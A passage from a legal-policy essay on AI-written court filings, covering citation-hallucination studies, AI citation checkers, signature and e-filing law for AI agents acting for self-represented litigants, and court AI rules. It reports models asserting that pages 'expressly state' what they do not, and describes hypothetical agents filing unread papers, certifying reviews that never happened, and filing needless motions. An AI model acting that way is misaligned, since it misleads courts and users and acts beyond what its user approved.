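False alarms are a bigger problem. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of all errors, up from 58.2% without the search tools, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Claude Opus 4.8 caught only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags would be lower in a draft with fewer errors than the test had. A lawyer can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but a layperson may respond to one by deleting the best case in her brief. Some false alarms occur because CourtListener has no record of a genuine case. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged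 65.9% of the genuine citations that CourtListener lacked, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested the fourth step on its own. He took real citations from court opinions and briefs, gave fourteen model configurations the text of the cited page, and asked whether the page supported the sentence citing it. When he swapped in an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93 to 100% of the time. When he changed only the page number within the same case, they detected it 37 to 61% of the time for opinions and 52 to 83% for briefs. In about two-thirds of its misses, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that isn't there. In one of these, the sentence was about how to read statements in context, but the page was about competition between Atlantic City casinos.

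A plain text search would have caught many of these failures. When GPT-5 failed to notice that a citation gave the wrong page, and the sentence contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. Telling the models to look for the quoted words helped, but it also made them reject more valid citations.

Models can miss false citations even when they have the whole opinion. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models full decisions of New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them, which a model had written for the test. The models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't address. Some of the accepted claims were correct statements of law that appeared nowhere in the decision. A chatbot's draft can easily contain this kind of error, citing a case for a correct rule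 that the case doesn't state.

Paid AI research tools need the same check. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that Westlaw's tool had cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and Ho, 2026) tested the tools that Westlaw and Lexis sell for comparing statutes across states and found them 58% and 64% accurate. Some apparent errors came from gaps in the official answer key, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

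### Newer models

Newer models have not made these checks unnecessary. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive default models in free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but the rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. They counted only invented cases and mismatched names, so the full error rate was higher. Demir cites this result as evidence that the problem isn't fading.

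GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, however, and the strongest models of late 2026 seem to invent far fewer citations. Akarajaradwong and colleagues asked 33 models questions about Thai law without a search tool and checked whether the statute sections they cited exist. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one out of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one out of 3,692. Small models did far worse, and one invented 53% of the sections it cited. There seem to be no comparable figures yet for American case law, which is probably harder because there are many more cases than statute sections. But it would be surprising if models this reliable on Thai statutes still invented one American case in fifteen.

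Errors of the third kind will probably last longer. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the models the sections the court had used, the commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72 to 92% of their answers. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models with search tools on 413 American legal research questions. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9%, though newer models have since overtaken it.

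A good research tool should also decline when it has no suitable case. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from court opinions that each cited a case and briefly described its holding. He removed the description and had models pick it out of five candidates or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 passages, he had replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct. The six chatbot-style models picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86% of these, including 67% for GPT-6 Luna and 81% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of text, picked a wrong one in 30%, but it also declined in 26% of the passages where the right description was among the candidates.

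These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, and choosing from a list differs from writing a brief, so the rates don't apply to a draft. But they suggest that asking a cheap chatbot "which case supports this?" is risky, because it will usually name a case even when none does.

### An example with 12 citations

Suppose the woman's opposition has 12 citations and each has a 5% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are sound is 0.95^12, or 54%, so there is a 46% chance of at least one false citation. A checker that catches 90% of false citations leaves each one with a 0.5% chance of being false and undetected. The chance of at least one undetected false citation is then 1 − 0.995^12, or about 6%.

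In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a draft on an obscure point needs many obscure cases. If one draft in ten has six false citations out of twelve and the other nine have none, the rate per citation is still 5%, but only 10% of drafts contain an error, and those drafts contain many more errors than the calculation suggests. So a user who finds one false citation should be more suspicious of the other eleven.

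The 90% catch rate is also an average over different kinds of error. If the drafting model rarely invents cases but often misdescribes real ones, most of the errors will be the kind the checker is worst at catching. If that lowers the catch rate to 50%, the chance that a false citation remains in the draft is 26%.

A second AI system may also share the first one's weaknesses. In the New York test, at least three of the seven models got the same claim wrong 8.5% of the time, according to Demir and Canbaz. Given the models' individual error rates, this would have happened only about 1.5% of the time if their errors had been independent. Mislabeled claims may explain some of the excess, but probably not most of it. A second model is still worth having. When Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if a second, very cheap model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%.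 However, the share of items sent to a person for review even though the right holding was there rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### What a layperson can check

Most people can do the first three steps for free, and these catch invented cases and quotations. The easiest way to make the work manageable is to cite fewer cases, since three that she has read are better than twelve that she hasn't. She can also copy the key sentence from each opinion instead of using the chatbot's paraphrase. Identifying the holding is harder, but she can at least check that the sentence comes from the majority opinion and describes the court's own view. She probably needs a law library to check a case's later history.

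How easily a litigant can check a citation also depends on where she lives. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly all court decisions since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that a simple search there is enough to check whether a case exists. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson argue in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that American courts can't fairly expect litigants to make the same check until their decisions are as easy to get.

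Checking a draft's citations won't reveal a case that the draft should cite but doesn't. An opposition with twelve correct citations can still lose because the chatbot left out one binding decision. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, calls these missing cases errors of omission and points out that the only way to find them is to redo the research.

Williams reports that there appears to be no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal work. The nearest evidence is a randomized trial with 127 law students, described in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Students who used an AI tool that retrieves real sources produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI, but law students have legal training that most self-represented litigants lack. A useful study would give people without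 lawyers a draft with planted errors of all four kinds, free databases and a deadline, then count the errors they find and the good citations they delete.

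## Signing and submitting through an agent

Once the woman in the debt case has checked her draft, someone has to sign it and send it to the court. An agent with her e-filing login could do both, and the docket would show only her name. For the filing to count, she must have signed it, and the agent must not have acted as her representative, because only a lawyer can do that.

No court seems to have ruled on either point for an AI agent that uploads papers through a user's account. The best guide is how courts treat assistants, relatives and friends who sign or submit papers for someone else. Most of that law is federal. State courts have their own rules, and some, like South Carolina's, still require a handwritten signature from most people without lawyers.

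### What counts as a signature

Rule 11(a) requires every paper to be signed by a lawyer or "by a party personally if the party is unrepresented." The court must strike (disregard) an unsigned paper unless the party promptly fixes the omission once someone points it out.

A typed name does not count as a signature on a paper court filing. Dale Becker, an Ohio prisoner who had sued over second-hand smoke, started an appeal by typing his name on a government form that had no instructions about signing. Months later, after the deadline had passed, the appeals court dismissed the appeal because he had not signed by hand. In *Becker v. Montgomery* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Rule 11 required a handwritten name or mark, but held unanimously that Becker could still add one after the deadline. The justices also accepted that new rules could adapt the requirement to new technology.

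Since 2018, under Rule 5(d)(3)(C), an electronic filing counts as a person's signature if it is made through that person's e-filing account, the person authorized it, and their name is on the signature block. If an agent types a litigant's name on the signature block and uploads the paper through her account with her authorization, she has signed it, but the same paper is unsigned if the agent has it printed and mailed instead.

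Rule 5 doesn't define "authorized," and users authorize agents in different ways. If the woman approves the exact document, that is clearly enough. If she tells the agent to file an answer she hasn't read, that is probably enough too, since people have always been able to sign things without reading them. If she only told the agent weeks earlier to deal with the lawsuit, her authorization is more doubtful, because she may not have known there was anything to file.

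*Only Attorneys & Pro Se Litigants May E-File*, a page from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains that under the court's local rule, the login and password together are the filer's signature, and that the court presumes the e-filer signed the document. The page relies partly on wording removed from Rule 5 in 2018, but the presumption also fits the current wording. If an agent logs in as the woman, the court will presume that she signed, and she would have to persuade it otherwise.

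This seems like the right starting point. Without it, a user could accept the agent's filing if it met a deadline but disown it if the citations were invented. Disowning the signature might not help her anyway, because under Rule 11(b) a person also vouches for a paper by "later advocating" it, for instance by relying on it at a hearing.

### Assistants, relatives and friends

An agent may be representing a litigant even if the signature on the filing is valid. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1654, lets parties "plead and conduct their own cases personally or by counsel." The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reads this as a complete list, so a party can act alone or through a lawyer but not through anyone else.

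Many bankruptcy courts let "filing agents" submit papers for lawyers and for the trustees who manage bankrupt estates, so the person who signs a paper doesn't have to be the one who submits it. According to *Filing Agents*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Nevada, the docket names the lawyer or trustee as the filer and omits the agent. Each agent has a separate login, and the lawyer can view a log of what the agent filed.

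The rules that let lawyers file through other people don't extend to a layperson's AI system. In Nevada's bankruptcy court, a filing agent must be an individual and can only register under a lawyer or trustee. Debtors without lawyers can't file electronically there, and the court tells them not to use a filing agent to get around this. The Northern District of California lets lawyers share a login with their staff, but its page doesn't give self-represented litigants the same permission.

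Courts have mostly refused to let relatives sign for a litigant, even with written permission. In *Alford v. Jeffreys*, a 2025 federal case in Nebraska, a power of attorney (a document that lets one person act for another in legal matters) expressly allowed a woman to sign and file legal papers in the petitioner's name. The judge held that she still couldn't sign his court papers unless she was a lawyer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho rejected the same argument from a man whose mother had signed his motion. In *Perry v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky likewise found no exception for a power of attorney in Rule 11 or § 1654.

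Courts make an exception for a "next friend," someone a court allows to act for a person who can't, such as a child. Christopher Crockett's mother did not have that status when she signed the notice of appeal against his robbery conviction, so the Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal in 1999.

In each of these cases, another person signed in the party's place. When an agent makes an authorized upload through the user's own account, Rule 5 treats the result as the user's signature, so there is no substitute signer to object to. This argument works well for an agent that submits one document on instruction, but less well for one that runs the whole case, because that agent also decides what to file and when, which is much closer to what a lawyer does. If a court did see the agent as a stand-in for the user, these cases would count against the user, because a box ticked in an app is weaker evidence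 of consent than a signed power of attorney.

Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, connects the current disputes over AI-written filings to *Robb v. Smith*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1841. The petition that began the suit was signed "John Smith, Sen., by Thomas Morgan, agent." Morgan had no law licence, so Robb, the defendant, asked the trial court to dismiss the suit. The trial court refused, but the Supreme Court reversed because Illinois law barred unlicensed people from starting a suit for someone else, whether they signed their own name or the other person's. The judges saw the rule as protecting litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders."

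On that reasoning, it would not matter that an AI agent types the user's name instead of its own. The concern about unskilled help also applies to a chatbot that invents cases. But *Robb* is a weak guide to what a court would do now, because it interprets one state's licensing statute and it is far from settled that such statutes cover software. Morgan also signed openly as an agent, while an upload through the user's account looks like the user's own act.

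### The motion that Jesse Andre didn't sign

The closest modern case involved both people and software. Jesse Andre, a federal prisoner, had lost a case about his placement in a halfway house and asked the court to reopen it. His motion had an image of his signature, although prisoners' computers have no software for adding one. The envelope had a Texas prison as its return address but was postmarked in Jacksonville, Florida.

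In July 2025 Judge Vernon Oliver issued an order to show cause, which required Andre to explain why he should not be sanctioned. Andre replied that a typing service had only typed and formatted his words. The government then searched his prison email and found that reply in a message headed "Your draft as requested." At a hearing in October, Andre admitted that friends outside prison had helped write his papers and that he had told them to have AI draft motions. They had also filed some papers for him so that he wouldn't miss deadlines.

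In *Andre v. Warden, FCI Danbury*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut held in November 2025 that Andre had not "personally" signed the motion. The judge called this "not a technical defect," because the court couldn't tell who was vouching for the contents. He also found at least one invented case, two invented quotations, and more than a dozen authorities that didn't support what the motion cited them for. He admonished Andre and struck the motion with prejudice, so Andre couldn't sign and refile it.

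A user who tells an agent to deal with a lawsuit is in a similar position to Andre. Software writes the paper, someone or something else sends it, and the person named on it may not have checked it. But Andre's friends filed by post, so the rule on authorized uploads didn't apply. An e-filing account would also have given the judge an identifiable person responsible for the paper, which he lacked. And Andre misled the court in two written replies, which the judge counted against him. A user who immediately admits that an agent filed the paper and offers to sign it would probably be allowed to.

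### Void or fixable

Under the nullity rule, a court treats a paper that a nonlawyer files for someone else as if it had never been filed. The party can't fix the paper by amending or signing it later.

The rule is harshest on people who start a case close to a deadline. Raul Gonzales had two years to sue a Texas prison sergeant over an incident on January 24, 1994. The Fifth Circuit recounts that another inmate, Willie Milton, sent the court an unsigned complaint for him, expecting the clerk to forward it to Gonzales to sign. The signed version reached the court on March 11, 1996, almost seven weeks too late. Prison Legal News' *Prisoner may not file unsigned complaint for another prisoner* reports that Gonzales had not seen the complaint before Milton filed it. For that reason, the appeals court refused to treat the signed version as filed on the date of the unsigned one, and Gonzales lost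 his claim.

Gonzales's case was decided in 1998, three years before the Supreme Court made missing signatures much easier to fix in *Becker*. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, used to treat an unsigned notice of appeal as void but now treats the missing signature as a technical error. But *Becker* concerned a man who had filled in his own form. In 2004 the Fifth Circuit relied on Gonzales's case again, holding that a suit filed by a clergyman for a child seeking disability benefits had not stopped the time limit for suing from running. So *Becker* may not help when someone else acted for the party, though it clearly helps a party who forgets to sign.

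Many courts have relaxed the nullity rule too. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Downtown Disposal Services, Inc. v. City of Chicago* (2012), a company president had filled in four of the clerk's blank forms to challenge fines over dumpsters. A company has to use a lawyer in court, so the city argued that the forms were void. By then it was too late to file new ones. The majority cited decisions from Maine, Oklahoma, Utah and Wisconsin that treat such papers as void. It cited many more that let the company correct them, including decisions from California, Florida, Texas and several federal appeals courts.

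The Illinois court held by four votes to three that there is "no automatic nullity rule." Judges there should ask whether the nonlawyer knew that the filing was improper, how much the nonlawyer did, how quickly the party corrected the mistake, and whether the mistake harmed the other side. The company could amend its papers because its president had only filled in names, dates and numbers, and an official had told him he had a right to appeal.

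An agent that files a single short answer would do fairly well under this test. Few users would know that anything was wrong with the filing, and the other side loses nothing if the user signs a copy a week later. An agent that has argued a case for six months would do worse, because its part in the case is far from minimal. The argument for voiding a filing is also weaker for a person than for a company, because the person could have filed the same document herself, while a company can never file without a lawyer.

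### An answer filed on the last day

Suppose the federal government sues a man over an unpaid student loan of $30,000. A process server hands him the papers on September 14, 2026, and he has 21 days to answer, until October 5. The court has given him an e-filing account, and he has told his agent to deal with the lawsuit. At 10 p.m. on October 5, the agent files an answer that he hasn't read. Two days later he opens it and finds an admission that he owes the full $30,000, although he has receipts for $4,000 in payments.

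The federal clerk's office can't refuse the answer just because its form is wrong, so the clerk dockets it and the judge handles any dispute about it.

| Treatment | Main support | Is the answer on time? | What he should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| He signed it | Rule 5(d)(3)(C) and the presumption in the Northern District of California | Yes | Correct the admission |
| Unsigned but curable | Rule 11(a) and *Becker* | Yes, if he promptly signs a copy | Read it, sign it and correct the admission |
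| Void | § 1654 and the nullity rule | No | File a new answer and ask the judge to excuse the delay |

If he signed the answer, he is responsible for its mistaken admission. The federal rules let him amend an answer like this once without permission within 21 days of serving it, so he has until October 26. After that, he needs the other side's consent or the judge's permission. By signing, he also vouched for a paper he never read, and the court could sanction him if it contains something worse than a wrong figure.

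If the answer is unsigned but can be corrected, someone first has to notice the problem. The docket shows his account and his name, so the issue may come up only if he mentions the agent. If he does and the government's lawyer objects on October 14, he can sign a copy that week and keep the October 5 date. If he ignores the objection, the judge must strike the answer.

If the answer is void, he has been late since midnight on October 5. The government can ask the clerk to enter his default, which is a formal record that he failed to respond, and the current Rule 55 requires the clerk to do so. Since the loan is for a fixed sum, the clerk must then enter judgment for that amount if the government requests it and the defendant still hasn't appeared. He can file his own answer and ask the judge to set the default aside, and judges often agree when the delay was only a few days. A plaintiff whose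 time to sue ran out on October 5 would have no such remedy, as Gonzales found.

Most judges would probably treat this answer as signed, because it came through the man's account with his name on it and he had asked the agent to handle the case. If he could show that he had never told the agent to file anything, the answer would be unsigned, and *Becker* would support letting him fix it. Judges seem least likely to void the answer, because that would punish him to benefit an opponent who has lost nothing. They would be more likely to void the agent's filings if it had started a lawsuit or run one for months.

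### Giving an agent the password

To submit documents, an agent needs access to the user's account. In the federal system, that usually means a login for PACER, the courts' service for reading case records. The same login also opens CM/ECF, their filing system. In July 2023 several federal courts warned users about sharing these logins. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Be Wary of Third-Party Access to PACER Credentials* (2023) cautions that giving them to an outside service, or adding the service as a second recipient of the court's email notices, lets it see sealed documents, which are closed to the public, "in violation of court order and Judicial Conference policy." The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of New York's *Protecting Your CM/ECF Account Credentials* (2023) warns about software that collects or organizes case filings.

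Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, replied to the courts in *Court warnings about our systems* (2023). It shares their concern about sealed documents but says its own systems are safe.

None of these warnings mentions AI agents, and they concern confidentiality, so they don't make a filing invalid. Sharing a login is clearly common. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey posted a June 2026 PACER notice that tells people who share an account to coordinate with their teams, and people who use outside software to check whether it needs changes. The courts seem to tolerate shared logins while warning that they can be dangerous.

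The danger to a self-represented litigant depends on whether the case involves sealed records. Someone in a student loan case probably has nothing under seal, but a parent in a case with sealed medical records could violate a court order by letting an agent open them, especially if the vendor stores what the agent reads. A user who lets the agent monitor her inbox for court notices runs the same risk, even if she never gives it a password.

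A shared login also makes it hard to prove who did what. *Preventing third-party services' access to restricted information in CM/ECF*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Illinois, tells users that the courts may record all their activity in the system. Such records might show a connection from a vendor's computers, but they wouldn't show whether the user had approved the document. Nevada's filing agents avoid part of this problem by having their own logins. If courts offered self-represented people a similar login for their software, limited to one case and easy to revoke, court staff could see which papers an agent had submitted, and users wouldn't have to share their passwords.

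According to the June 2026 notice, the system will ask some users to change their passwords and will lock an account after the user skips the request three times. An agent that keeps clicking "skip" could also lock its user out on the day an answer is due.

### E-filing by default

Many people without lawyers can't give an agent a federal e-filing login because they don't have one. They can currently file electronically only if a court order or local rule allows it. According to a 2025 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, more than two-thirds of federal district courts allow it at least case by case, but 29 generally prohibit it.

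The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published in August, would reverse the default by letting people representing themselves use the e-filing system in their own cases unless an order or local rule prohibited it. They also wouldn't have to mail separate copies of later papers to anyone who gets the court's electronic notices. The Conference's *Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026) records that the committee voted unanimously to publish the e-filing proposals for comment.

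The main argument for the change is fairness. Lawyers can usually file until midnight, and nearly a third of responses in federal district courts arrive after 5 p.m., when the counter is closed to people filing on paper. In 2023 interviews, staff at courts that let people without lawyers use e-filing or another electronic route were mostly positive, citing less paper to handle. Committee members worried about improper filings, cybersecurity, training and the burden on clerks. Some members of the bankruptcy committee still have reservations and may oppose the final version.

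Courts could still require training or a certification, exclude prisoners, keep certain documents such as notices of appeal out of the system, and revoke a particular person's access. They could ban everyone without a lawyer from it only if the ban had reasonable exceptions or if they offered another electronic route, such as email or an upload page. Requiring people to ask for permission would count as having reasonable exceptions if the court decided requests by reasonable criteria.

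The new default would also cover only papers filed after a case has begun. An agent could more easily upload an answer or a motion, but the change wouldn't by itself let the growing number of people who sue without a lawyer start their cases electronically.

The proposed text of Rule 5 doesn't mention AI, and neither does the committee's note on it or the memo by Catherine Struve, the law professor who coordinated the project. The proposal would move the sentence on signatures within the rule without changing its wording, so "authorized" would remain undefined. The note states that people who are neither parties nor lawyers get no right to use the system. That would stop a helper from claiming an account, but it doesn't address a helper, human or software, that uses the party's account.

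The bankruptcy version refers to an "individual" instead of a "party" because the committee feared that readers might otherwise think a nonhuman litigant could represent itself. Struve adds that it makes no sense to talk about an artificial entity having its own filing account and signing documents. The committee and Struve had companies in mind, but the wording would also keep an AI system from holding an account in its own name.

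A court could probably control agents through its conditions for access to the filing system. It might require users to certify that they have read each paper before it is filed, or forbid them to share their login. Conditions would then vary by district, and an agent would have to check the local ones before filing.

The public can comment on the draft until February 15, 2027, and anyone who wants to testify must ask by December 8, 2026. The proposal then needs the approval of the rules committees, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court would have to send it to Congress by May 1, 2028, and it would take effect on December 1, 2028, unless Congress intervened. The committees can still revise the text and notes after the comment period, so they have time to explain what a user must do to authorize a filing.

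## Court rules on AI filings, heavy filers and hidden instructions

The federal committees are still deciding who may file electronically, but many courts have already made rules about AI in filings, mostly in response to hallucinated citations. A court can rely on Rule 11, require filers to disclose AI use or certify that a human checked the paper, require everyone to verify their authorities whatever tool they used, or ban AI. Judges designed these rules for a person who at least looks at a paper before sending it, so the rules work less well when an agent signs the paper, ticks the boxes and submits it.

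### Relying on Rule 11

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia has no standing orders (orders that apply to every case before a judge or court) on AI. Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026) reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema confirmed in June that the court's Alexandria division doesn't plan to issue any. She added that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions. Rule 11 also binds people without lawyers, so her warning presumably applies to them.

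Jonathan Tropp, a partner at the law firm Day Pitney, argued for this approach when Connecticut's courts proposed an AI rule. He found it "ironic" that courts think they need a new rule for something already within their power, according to Day Pitney's *Conn.'s Proposed AI Rule Not A Shock To Attys*. Courts can also warn people without making a rule. In September 2025, federal judges in Connecticut began putting notices on new dockets that announce a "no-tolerance policy" for hallucinated citations, whether or not AI produced them (Sawicki, *Conn. Judges Add 'No-Tolerance' AI Warnings To New Dockets*, 2025). But a litigant whose agent reads the docket for her may never see the notice.

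Rule 11 has a small gap. The signer certifies that the filing's legal contentions are "warranted by existing law," but a contention can meet that standard even if a chatbot invented the case cited to support it. Judges have still sanctioned people under Rule 11 for invented cases, so the gap matters less in practice than the rule's wording suggests.

Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, has asked the federal rules committee to have people who sign court filings also certify that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited" (Barksdale, 2026, *Rules Suggestion*). She took the wording from the Florida Supreme Court, which had adopted it the day before her letter, and hopes the change will prevent more standing orders from individual judges. Her letter is only a suggestion. If the committee first published the change in August 2027, it would take effect in December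 2029 on the usual schedule.

### Disclosure and bans

Several of Florida's judicial circuits required filers to disclose AI use until the state's Supreme Court stopped them in 2026. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require disclosure for ex parte material, meaning papers that one side gives the judge without the usual notice to the other. Disclosure makes more sense there because the other side may have no chance to catch an invented case. Canada's Federal Court applies the requirement more broadly. Since December 2023, it has expected parties, with or without lawyers, to declare when AI generated content in a document they prepared for the case.

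A judge can also ask an individual litigant about AI use. In *Branden Driver v. Super Steel LLC* (2026), a federal court told a self-represented plaintiff to file a statement about his AI use by January 30, 2026. Before deciding how to screen his amended complaints, the court wanted to know how much he had used AI. It was also concerned about their length and the number of claims in them.

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, calls disclosure regimes "a hopeless enterprise" in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025). He argues that detectors make mistakes and at best catch the least sophisticated users. He also expects AI to become so common that disclosing it will be like disclosing the use of a search engine. He is probably right about this, given how common AI drafting already is in Santa Clara.

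An agent can easily and truthfully add a sentence stating that AI helped prepare the document. But the judge could not tell from that sentence whether the user had edited the draft for a week or never opened it. It would be more useful to know whether the agent submitted the document and whether the user had read it, but none of these rules requires anyone to disclose either fact.

Judge Michael Newman of the Southern District of Ohio went furthest in 2023, with a standing order that prohibited lawyers and self-represented parties from using AI to prepare any filing. He exempted legal and internet search engines. Many of those now include AI summaries, so the exemption covers much of what the order was supposed to prohibit. A court also can't easily tell a careful AI draft from a human one. Arbel considers bans unfair because they hurt the people with the most to gain from AI.

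### Certificates and duties to verify

In late 2023 the Fifth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider a rule specifically on generative AI. According to Strench's *The Fifth Circuit Takes on Generative AI*, the rule would have required litigants to certify that they had reviewed and verified any AI-generated content, and the court could have struck a document that didn't comply. In June 2024 the court decided not to adopt it.

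New York has a model rule that ties a similar certificate to the signature. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in force since June 1, makes it state policy that courts should neither ban AI nor make people disclose its use, but it lets judges who still want a rule adopt the model. Before a judge who has adopted it, anyone who uses AI must "carefully review" the paper and make sure that it contains no fabricated material, and their signature certifies that they did.

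The model rule also expects users to understand their tool's "capabilities and limitations." Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, objects that nobody has the evidence needed to do this, since existing studies don't show how serious the errors in AI legal work are or how easily people notice them. He thinks courts are substituting procedure for evidence, and that this harms the people least able to test a tool.

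In February 2026, the rules committee for Connecticut's trial courts considered a verification certificate for lawyers but took no action, according to Government Technology. On June 23, the judges issued Section 4-9, which took effect immediately and also covers people without lawyers. Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a filing must "independently verify" the citations, authorities and evidence it produced. Someone who doesn't can lose the case. The rule lists specific AI products and also covers "similar technology." Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors* reports that the state's Supreme and Appellate Courts have since published their own rules.

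The duties in Section 4-9 and New York's model rule apply only to people who used AI, so a judge who finds an invented case may first have to establish where it came from. Florida avoided this problem by applying its rule to everyone who signs a filing, whatever tool they used. Since June 15, under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) and the rule change it accompanied, signers have represented that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited." The court also forbade lower courts to impose their own disclosure or certification requirements, because it wanted to replace differing local rules.

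The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would go further by having signers represent that they had reviewed the filing and "verified its accuracy," including that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The court expected the change to take effect on October 1, but the orders it had released by early November include final changes to two other rules and no final approval of this one.

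A litigant who searched carefully and still missed a convincing fake would not violate Barksdale's clause, which would cover only what the signer believes after reasonable inquiry. The same litigant would have made a false representation under Florida's clause on authorities, which has no such qualification, though the judge could choose not to sanction her.

These rules are less clear about real cases cited for points they don't support. A Florida filing might give the right name, volume and page but misstate what the case decided, and lawyers could argue about whether that is "accurately cited." The Texas proposal covers fabricated holdings, but its official comment excludes disputes over how to interpret real authorities, and a chatbot's misreading of a case could be treated as either.

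### When the agent ticks the box

The man in the student loan case hadn't read the answer his agent filed. Suppose it cited no cases and its only error was admitting that he owed the full $30,000. The table shows how each court's rule would apply if he had filed that answer there.

| Rule | Who must comply | Status | Does the unread answer violate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 alone (Eastern District of Virginia) | Every signer | In force | Probably not, since it covers claims and denials and this is an admission |
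| Barksdale's addition to Rule 11 | Every signer | Suggested in May 2026 | No, the answer cites no authorities |
| Disclosure (Santa Clara) | Anyone filing ex parte material | In force | No, an answer is not ex parte material |
| Human-review certificate (Fifth Circuit) | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Rejected in June 2024 | Yes, if the agent certified a review |
| Model rule (New York) | Anyone who uses AI, before judges who adopt it | Available since June 1, 2026 | Yes, he didn't review it |
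| Section 4-9 (Connecticut) | Anyone who uses generative AI | In force since June 23, 2026 | Probably not, since it covers citations, authorities and evidence |
| Rule 2.515 (Florida) | Every signer | In force, amended June 15, 2026 | Yes, he didn't read it |
| Rule 13 (Texas) | Every signer | Proposed, not final by early November 2026 | Yes, he didn't verify it |

Only the rules that require a person to read or check the whole paper cover this answer. Florida already required signers to represent that they had read the document, and he would violate that older clause, not the one the court added in 2026. Courts have been writing rules about citations because they worry about invented cases, but for filings submitted by agents, it matters more whether anyone read the paper.

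A court rule might not get anyone to read the answer, even if the answer violates it. Courts use certificates partly to make people read what they sign, but an agent can complete the certificate itself. The paper then goes out unread, and the court also receives a false statement. An authorized upload counts as the user's signature, so the false statement probably counts as his too. The Santa Clara rules come closest to addressing this, since they place responsibility for AI output on whoever "authorizes or uses it."

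The agent could also check the filing, or have a second AI system do so, before certifying anything. Connecticut and New York require an independent check but don't define "independent". Both put the duty on a person, so a judge would probably not accept a check done only by software. Demir's tests suggest that the judge would be right to reject it, at least if a cheap model did the check, since the cheap models usually picked a holding even when none of the options was correct.

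### Why clerks accept nearly everything

None of these rules does much about volume, because someone can verify every citation in 50 pointless filings.

A federal rule requires clerks to docket even a paper in the wrong form. Its drafters thought judges should decide whether to turn papers away, partly because a person whose paper comes back may miss a deadline and lose her rights. State clerks can often send a paper back, but they don't decide whether a claim has merit. Connecticut's Section 4-9 expressly relieves clerks of checking whether filings comply with it.

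The first real screening applies to people who can't afford the federal filing fee, which is a little over $400. When someone asks a court to waive the fee, a judge reads the complaint, usually before the defendant is served. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1915(e)(2), the judge must dismiss the case if it is frivolous or malicious, if it would fail even if its factual allegations were true, or if it seeks money from someone who is immune. Judges often let the plaintiff correct and refile the complaint. The defendant doesn't have to do anything unless the case survives this review.

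This works well for a short, hopeless complaint, but a chatbot can produce a long one with dozens of claims, and the judge has to work through it all. Length alone is rarely enough to end a case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed a case brought by a plaintiff named Guertin because his complaint had many problems besides being too long and too complex. The court said it would have let him amend the complaint if those had been the only problems.

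This screening also doesn't apply to most self-represented plaintiffs, since nearly two-thirds of those in Cohen-Sasson's recent data had no fee waiver. A judge can dismiss a frivolous complaint even if the plaintiff paid the filing fee, but no general statute requires judges to check whether paid complaints are frivolous.

Screening also does little about what people file once a case is under way. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, a plaintiff named Brewer filed a motion asking the judge to rule on another of his motions. The judge replied that such motions "are not helpful" and that work on a case "slows to a halt" when a party keeps filing unnecessary ones. An agent that checks the docket every morning and treats silence as a problem could easily file the same kind of motion.

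### Prefiling orders and the Sauve case

When someone repeatedly abuses the courts, a judge can issue a prefiling order. The clerk then files that person's papers only if a judge has read and approved them. Appeals courts generally require judges to give the person a chance to object first, to set out the record of abusive filings, and to restrict filing no more than necessary.

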